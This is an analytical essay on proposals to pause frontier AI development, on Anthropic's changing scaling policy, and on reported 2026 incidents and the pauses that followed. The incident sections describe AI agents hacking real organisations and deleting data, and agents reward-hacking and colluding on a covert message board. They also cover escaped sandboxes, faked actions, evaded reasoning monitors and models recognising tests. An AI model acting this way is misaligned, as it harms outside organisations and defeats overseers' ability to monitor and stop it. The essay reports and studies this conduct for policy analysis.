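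Participants in the debate proposed that governments enforce a pause by monitoring powerful chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join. This could work as long as frontier training needs large numbers of specialized chips, but excluded countries would eventually get better at making their own. Tegmark thought that people exaggerated the problem with China, since the Communist Party has restricted its own technology companies more than the US government has and would not want one of them to build something that could overthrow it. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments can slow AI down. But approval of finished products is much easier to enforce than a halt to training, and a government could require it while secretly funding the training that a pause would forbid.

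Karnofsky's position depends on this difference between the ideal pause and the likely one. If everyone shared his views, regulators would impose a worldwide pause on making general-purpose AI more capable, building more of the chips best suited to large training runs, and researching methods that would help with either. Including chips would remove most of the overhang. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before development went further. He thought this cycle might last for decades. One commenter replied that the public would not accept it, because a halt on chips for more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia.

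Campaigning for such a pause might instead produce a partial one. Some countries might not join. A ban might cover large training runs but not chips, new methods or later improvements to existing models. Loopholes and weak enforcement might make compliance effectively voluntary, in which case the developers most concerned about risk, including the careful lab, would stop while the least concerned raced ahead. That would be worse than a failed campaign, and it would raise R_F, the formula's term for the risk if a pause fails or leaks.

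Karnofsky was unsure about partial pauses in general but judged two imagined cases, both with low confidence:

- Congress bans training runs above roughly the current largest size until there is a scientific way to bound the risks, and the public broadly supports it. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, no international agreement and no limits on chips or methods.
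- A president orders a similar halt that the next administration will probably cancel, with patchy enforcement. Karnofsky thought this would be bad.

The two bans have nearly the same technical gaps, but the first would probably last. It would also signal to other countries that the United States took the danger seriously, which might lead to a wider agreement. The second would probably end suddenly, with a stock of chips and methods ready to use.

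Karnofsky put more effort into responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance which abilities would require which safeguards and promises to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky expected this approach to attract a broader coalition than an immediate stop, because people who think the danger is remote can support a pause that begins only if the danger appears, but also wrote that such policies were not enough without regulation. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One commenter reasonably asked how far these ties explained Karnofsky's preference for company policies over a pause, although they do not affect whether the case against partial pauses is sound.

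The 2023 objection that has changed least is that a pause could sideline careful developers. Anthropic repeated it in June 2026, arguing that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026).

### Temporary pauses that last

Matthew Barnett raised a different worry in *The Possibility Of An Indefinite AI Pause*, that a temporary pause could become indefinite. Governments have turned temporary bans on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering into permanent ones, and regulators can become so strict that an industry stops growing. Barnett expected that a long AI pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang all at once, or need increasingly harsh international enforcement.

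Heninger's research supports the first half of this. When a ban is due to expire, a coalition strong enough to pass it usually still exists, while the industry that opposes it has grown poorer. This also weakens the overhang objection, since a ban that never ends causes no jump. An opponent of pausing can fear both a permanent ban and a jump after a temporary one, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other becomes.

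American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar in 1975 replaced the ban with rules that allowed most of the work and prohibited the riskiest experiments. Regulators have since relaxed some of those rules, though the field is still more tightly regulated than before the ban. The scientists could restart because they could say which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. Nobody can yet do that for a model far more capable than today's. A pause that lasts until developers prove their systems safe could therefore last a very long time, and a conditional pause has the same weakness once it has begun.

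How bad a permanent ban would be depends on what happens without advanced AI. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but it puts the chance of extinction or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50%, with engineered pandemics the most likely cause. On those estimates, a permanent ban is worse than no ban, but a short pause can still be well worth having. The paper also argues that a permanent ban is probably impossible, because governments would not confiscate ordinary computers once people could train powerful AI on them. In a forecasting tool, even drastic limits on compute delayed the arrival of advanced AI only from 2040 to 2070.

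### Stopping and restarting in 2026

*Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) updates the case against a pause now that politicians have begun to propose one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that AI development is in an unusually favorable position, which stopping it would put at risk. Developers have found new methods about as early as the hardware could support them, so there is little unused computing power for a breakthrough to exploit. Several private companies lead, and no single company or government controls the frontier. Democracies control most of the supply chain.

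A halt to data centers would crash the AI market, and Leicht doubts that the industry would re-form on the same terms. If only the United States stopped, chips, money and researchers would move elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic governments. A treaty could prevent this, but negotiating one would take far longer than passing a domestic bill, and politicians facing an election would choose the bill. Leicht also expects the campaign to do harm if it fails, because moderates would condemn the pause to show that they are not against technology. The 2023 letter largely avoided this harm.

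This argument partly conflicts with the older one about overhang. If a pause crashed the market, investors would buy fewer chips, so less unused computing power would build up for labs to use when the pause ended. The argument is also much stronger against a ban on American data centers than against a halt to training that several countries agreed to and could verify, which would leave the companies and the supply chain where they are. The claim that hardware limits leave time to correct mistakes is harder to accept now that AI is speeding up its own development.

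The AI Futures Project recommends nearly the reverse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He was responding to Amodei, who still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and favors a slower pace.

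Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary and worth a gamble. Leicht thinks gradual measures such as transparency rules and outside audits can handle the risks, so the gamble is unnecessary. Lifland's plan also depends on a country being able to stop, negotiate for a while and resume with most of its lead intact, but Leicht objects that the chips, money and researchers may have left by then.

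## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier, and its promises to stop

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker promises that depend on what its rivals do, and seven months later its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. The company defends all of this by arguing that a careful lab at the frontier makes AI safer.

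### The Race to the Top

The theory assumes that many organizations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic helps. In Amodei's view, a careful company that abstained would either deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. By taking part, it can change how people build AI. Amodei argues in the November 2026 essay that the chance of disaster depends on what safeguards developers add, how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-made AI systems may also be among the best defenses against badly made ones.

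One company's good choices would achieve little if its rivals ignored them, so Amodei relies on Anthropic's example to influence them and calls the process a Race to the Top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Its published risk analyses can help governments and the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people whom other companies want to hire. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

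Amodei says that the Race to the Top theory does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But a leading company has more influence over its rivals, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the theory still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, it supports being near the frontier more than pushing it forward.

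The spread of company safety policies is the best evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's lead. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require similar ones. However, OpenAI and Google might have written such policies anyway. The research group ARC Evals originated the approach, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* notes that the British government was also advocating it.

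The evidence on recruitment is Amodei's own experience. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs about AI, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its first Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level specifies the safeguards required for models with a given range of abilities. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or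 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for a level.

To notice the danger in time, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test would have no more than four times the threshold's effective compute at the next, so it would still be short of the danger.

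If a test set off an alarm before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked whether the alarm was false. If it was real, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model was already past the threshold, the company would lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

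Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Supporters called such policies "pauses done right". As with the conditional pause proposed in the 2023 debate, a lab pauses when a model shows a dangerous ability and resumes once its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic argued when it announced its policy that this turns commercial pressure into a reason to do safety research, because a lab must solve the safety problem before it can keep scaling. Anthropic's researchers could also use the strongest models from the previous level to develop safeguards for the next one.

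Critics doubted that such a pause would ever happen. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 and promised only to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. It guessed that ASL-4 models might survive and spread in the real world or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic also conceded that no test could put a true upper limit on a model's abilities and that a misaligned ASL-4 model might hide them. The company wrote the thresholds and ran most of the tests itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its mission.

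### From a promise to a set of conditions

The policy did make Anthropic build better safeguards. The company says the policy pushed it to develop its ASL-3 measures, activated in May 2025, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

But by then Anthropic had loosened its rules for when to pause. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could estimate it with confidence. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of policy changes that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each new level in advance. Anthropic still presented its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

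By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. On February 10 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one for automating AI research, but said that ruling this threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished.

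Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the institute GovAI, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic explained that ambiguous test results made a weak public case for action, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

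Anthropic's latest *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since July 2026 and gives a fuller version of the argument about rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone. It makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress by helping with research.

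| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and to delay until it can |
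| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first promise is to give up a lead over competitors, or "burn" it, in Carlsmith's phrase. That would gain little time if American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not have to.

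The third promise suggests a limit to the Race to the Top. Even Anthropic promises to copy a rival's better practice only when the cost is reasonable, and it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Less careful companies are unlikely to copy a practice as expensive as a pause.

Anthropic has also had difficulty defining the trigger. One test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, largely because AI is doing the research. If a normal year brought progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before is not directly comparable with the threshold,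 because it covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy compares overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with broader disclosure requirements. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show the full version to at least 200 employees, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it.

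Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In its defense, Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. But the complaint is reasonable, because the company knew about competition in 2023 and had refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. If it had meant its promise to depend on what rivals did, it could have said so then.

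Whether the change makes the world less safe depends partly on how careless Anthropic's rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the danger fell when the leader insisted on total safety and lost the race, so Anthropic's argument requires rivals that are considerably more careless than the follower in that model. Some of them may well be. The policy requires Anthropic to compare its safeguards with its competitors' in any Risk Report that relies on this argument, so outsiders will have some evidence to judge by.

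### Amodei's turn toward slowing down

Amodei still rejected a pause in 2025. By September 2026 he had concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow capability growth so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons. The first is that recursive self-improvement had been making AI advance drastically faster since about that summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside companies. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

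The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
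- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei says a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry. That supports the claim that a frontier lab can influence policy, although the recommendation is not binding.

Amodei believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment. The argument in his essay depends on how much researchers can learn from current models, but he does not estimate how quickly the research would advance. Lifland thinks a year or two would not be enough, even with AI's help.

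An extra year or two is also longer than any lead a single American lab is likely to have, which is why most of the plan concerns coordination. Using the invented numbers from the formula, suppose that slowing down cuts the risk from 30% to 20% in the case where the careful lab finishes first. If the lab's chance of being first stays at 0.6, total risk falls from 38% to 32%. If the lab slows down while others don't, and its chance of being first drops to 0.4, total risk is 38%, the same as before.

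Amodei's view has changed less than it may appear. In November he still opposed a pause, partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, whereas the 2023 policy at least specified tests that would lead to a halt.

### Incidents and test results

In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's own models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the tests, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

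Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

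Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real, though it carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

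When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it treated them mostly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in making strong claims about what they believed. It now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they pursued their task recklessly even when it could cause harm.

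An experiment supports this reading. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the preceding context were also much more likely to recognize signs of a real system.

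During the incidents, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released products, and Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated, hid evidence or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behavior in later tests. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A misconfiguration can't explain every case, because the UK AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

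The record is mixed as evidence about a careful lab. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, publicly corrected its first explanation and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. Few companies would disclose so much about their own failures. But its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and a lab cannot hold back a model because of a flaw it has not noticed.

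Newer models do better on tests that imitate the incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one such test, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Later tests put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

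These improvements are hard to interpret because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 said so more often than other recent Claude models. In a December 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that expects researchers to be watching may behave better. But a test could also exaggerate how harmfully models would behave in the real world. In the imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Either way, a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if models could not tell tests from real use.

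### Whether a careful lab is careful enough

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic can pull its rivals toward its own standards but thinks those standards are still "woefully inadequate". By racing to build superintelligence while setting an example, the company encourages others to race as well as to follow its standards. That does more harm than good if the example falls far short of what safety requires, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set one from second place. Amodei answers that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But those sacrifices are stronger evidence of good intentions than of safe models. The 2026 incidents support Mowshowitz on this point, because they exposed serious flaws that one of the most safety-minded labs had failed to detect.

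Greenblatt has argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk from a system is very low. He thinks the research would be too difficult to finish in time, and competition would discourage companies from waiting for it. Anthropic's change of policy fits this prediction. It still recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety, but if less careful rivals are close, it won't promise to stop until it has one.

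A defender of Anthropic can reply that it is worth having the lab at the frontier even without a complete safety case. Monitors that block most harmful actions reduce the danger even if nobody can prove they block all of them, so a lab that uses them is safer than one that does not. This is a good reason to prefer Anthropic to a more careless lab, but it does not show that Anthropic is safer than a successful pause, because the remaining risk could still be large.

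Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even a well-meaning company may be the wrong one to set its own limits. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that the concerns were not strong enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties.

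Amodei accepts much of this. He called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic too. Until such a law passes, Anthropic's leaders decide whether to keep limits like the 14-day waiting period and the six-week training delay, and METR can report what it finds inside the company but cannot order it to stop a training run.

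## OpenAI's runaway agents and the pauses that followed

OpenAI twice halted part of its most advanced training in 2026 because its agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. No law or agreement required it to stop. Both pauses were short and covered only one company, but they are the closest thing so far to a test of a pause.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first halt followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, without internet access. It also left off some of the safeguards it puts on released products, to see what the models could do.

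Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. But the agents rarely gave up. Those that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which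 the public can use. The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, looking for clues about how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but they expected the program to check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

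The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in anyway. A few refused, and some acted to stop others from transferring private data. The group got into dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

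Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI traces much of their behavior to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. During a training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate cheating became more common and training rewarded it. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased.

### Ten weeks of missed warnings

An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, during training. In late May an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.

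Hugging Face announced a security breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, which was 68 days after the first message, and the company connected the alarm to the breach the next day.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flag dangerous plans, but it did not run them on these tests. The company later ran its current monitors on records of the incident and found they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The protections on released products would have helped too. ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100.

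Much of the danger therefore came from tests of a model the public never used. A pause only on training would have left that risk in place.

The investigation also showed how hard it is for outsiders to check a lab. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. There was too much text to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one investigator called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

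### The pause announced in August

OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restarted them one at a time as they met stricter security rules. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

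On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The cheating had grown during this stage of training, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points, and extend its monitoring. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment.

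The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first, but it did not say how much would be enough. It also did not answer questions about when the two weeks had begun, according to Shepparton News.

Much of the company's other work continued, including smaller training runs and customer products. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which is a fair description of an episode that fell short of a full pause.

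The new rules require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. In a close race this is a real disadvantage.

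### The pause in September and October

The next escape, on September 20, was much smaller. A research model tasked with looking up information got around the network restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

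This time OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and paused internal work in which the models used tools. ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to its models kept running. The halt lasted from September 20 to October 1, though OpenAI did not announce it until September 25. Earlier that day it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer.

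OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again. The White House was not pressing for a halt, and President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex new behavior.

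OpenAI planned a new run with more alignment training instead of resuming the one in which the model had escaped. On October 23 it described its new safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. These models found escapes from hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

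OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the wider safeguards that followed the two pauses. A central control can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Jobs also stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one review before OpenAI's staff can use it and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers every internal use involving tools, because isolated environments alone had failed to contain the models.

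### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI's biggest visible improvement was in noticing trouble faster. In the summer, its agents communicated without permission for more than two months before an alarm led to a full investigation. In September, the alert came after 15 minutes. The September escape was simpler and may have been easier to spot, but OpenAI was also watching activity it hadn't monitored before.

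The pauses also show that a leading lab can stop important work at short notice without shutting down its business. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after it disclosed the August pause. A week later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The first pause may have hurt OpenAI in other ways, but it did not leave the company short of customers.

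There is little evidence on whether rivals gained, partly because OpenAI's closest competitor slowed down too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, according to 北京商报. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had resumed most of the paused work under new safeguards by September 1. Because the slowdowns overlapped, it is hard to tell what would have happened if OpenAI had paused alone.

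The halts were also too short to test the main objections to a pause. An eleven-day halt would use up about an eighth of a three-month lead. At the recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the compute behind notable models would increase by about 4% in that time, so hardly any overhang could build up. A pause of a year or more could use up much more of a lead and create a much larger overhang.

OpenAI has not shown that it solved an alignment problem during either pause. The changes it made before restarting were mostly about containment: better isolation, closer monitoring and faster ways to stop a job. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but credits advances the company had been working on for a long time. The model that escaped in September did so despite training that already penalized that kind of behavior. This is not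 decisive evidence of failure, because a model in the middle of training has not finished learning from the penalties.

Containment is still valuable because it reduces state hazard, the danger from models already in use, and can prevent a repeat of the July attack. A company can also partly finish this work in a few weeks. But the case for a longer pause depends on research that would make models less inclined to misbehave, and neither halt provides much evidence of how quickly that research would advance.

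OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to fix and when to restart. This worked fairly well for incidents it noticed, but an unnoticed problem would not have triggered a pause. The company has shown some interest in changing this arrangement. Siddiqui reports that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs, although an agreement could be difficult. In a policy plan the same month, OpenAI also promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

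### Harder to monitor

On September 6, between the two pauses, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why he was warning that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His warning carries some weight because he is chief scientist of a company that profits from scaling.

His argument begins with the weaknesses of current alignment methods. One method rewards a model for behaving well during training, but it may fail in situations that training did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules. Another method relies on examples of good behavior in a model's training text, but enough further training on very hard goals can teach the model to distort good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

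Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in a new situation, so they have to watch what it does. Pachocki therefore thinks the ability to check alignment is arguably even more important at present than the methods for producing it. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. The company tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

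Pachocki reports that this tool is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people or other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions in training.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out any reasoning at all.

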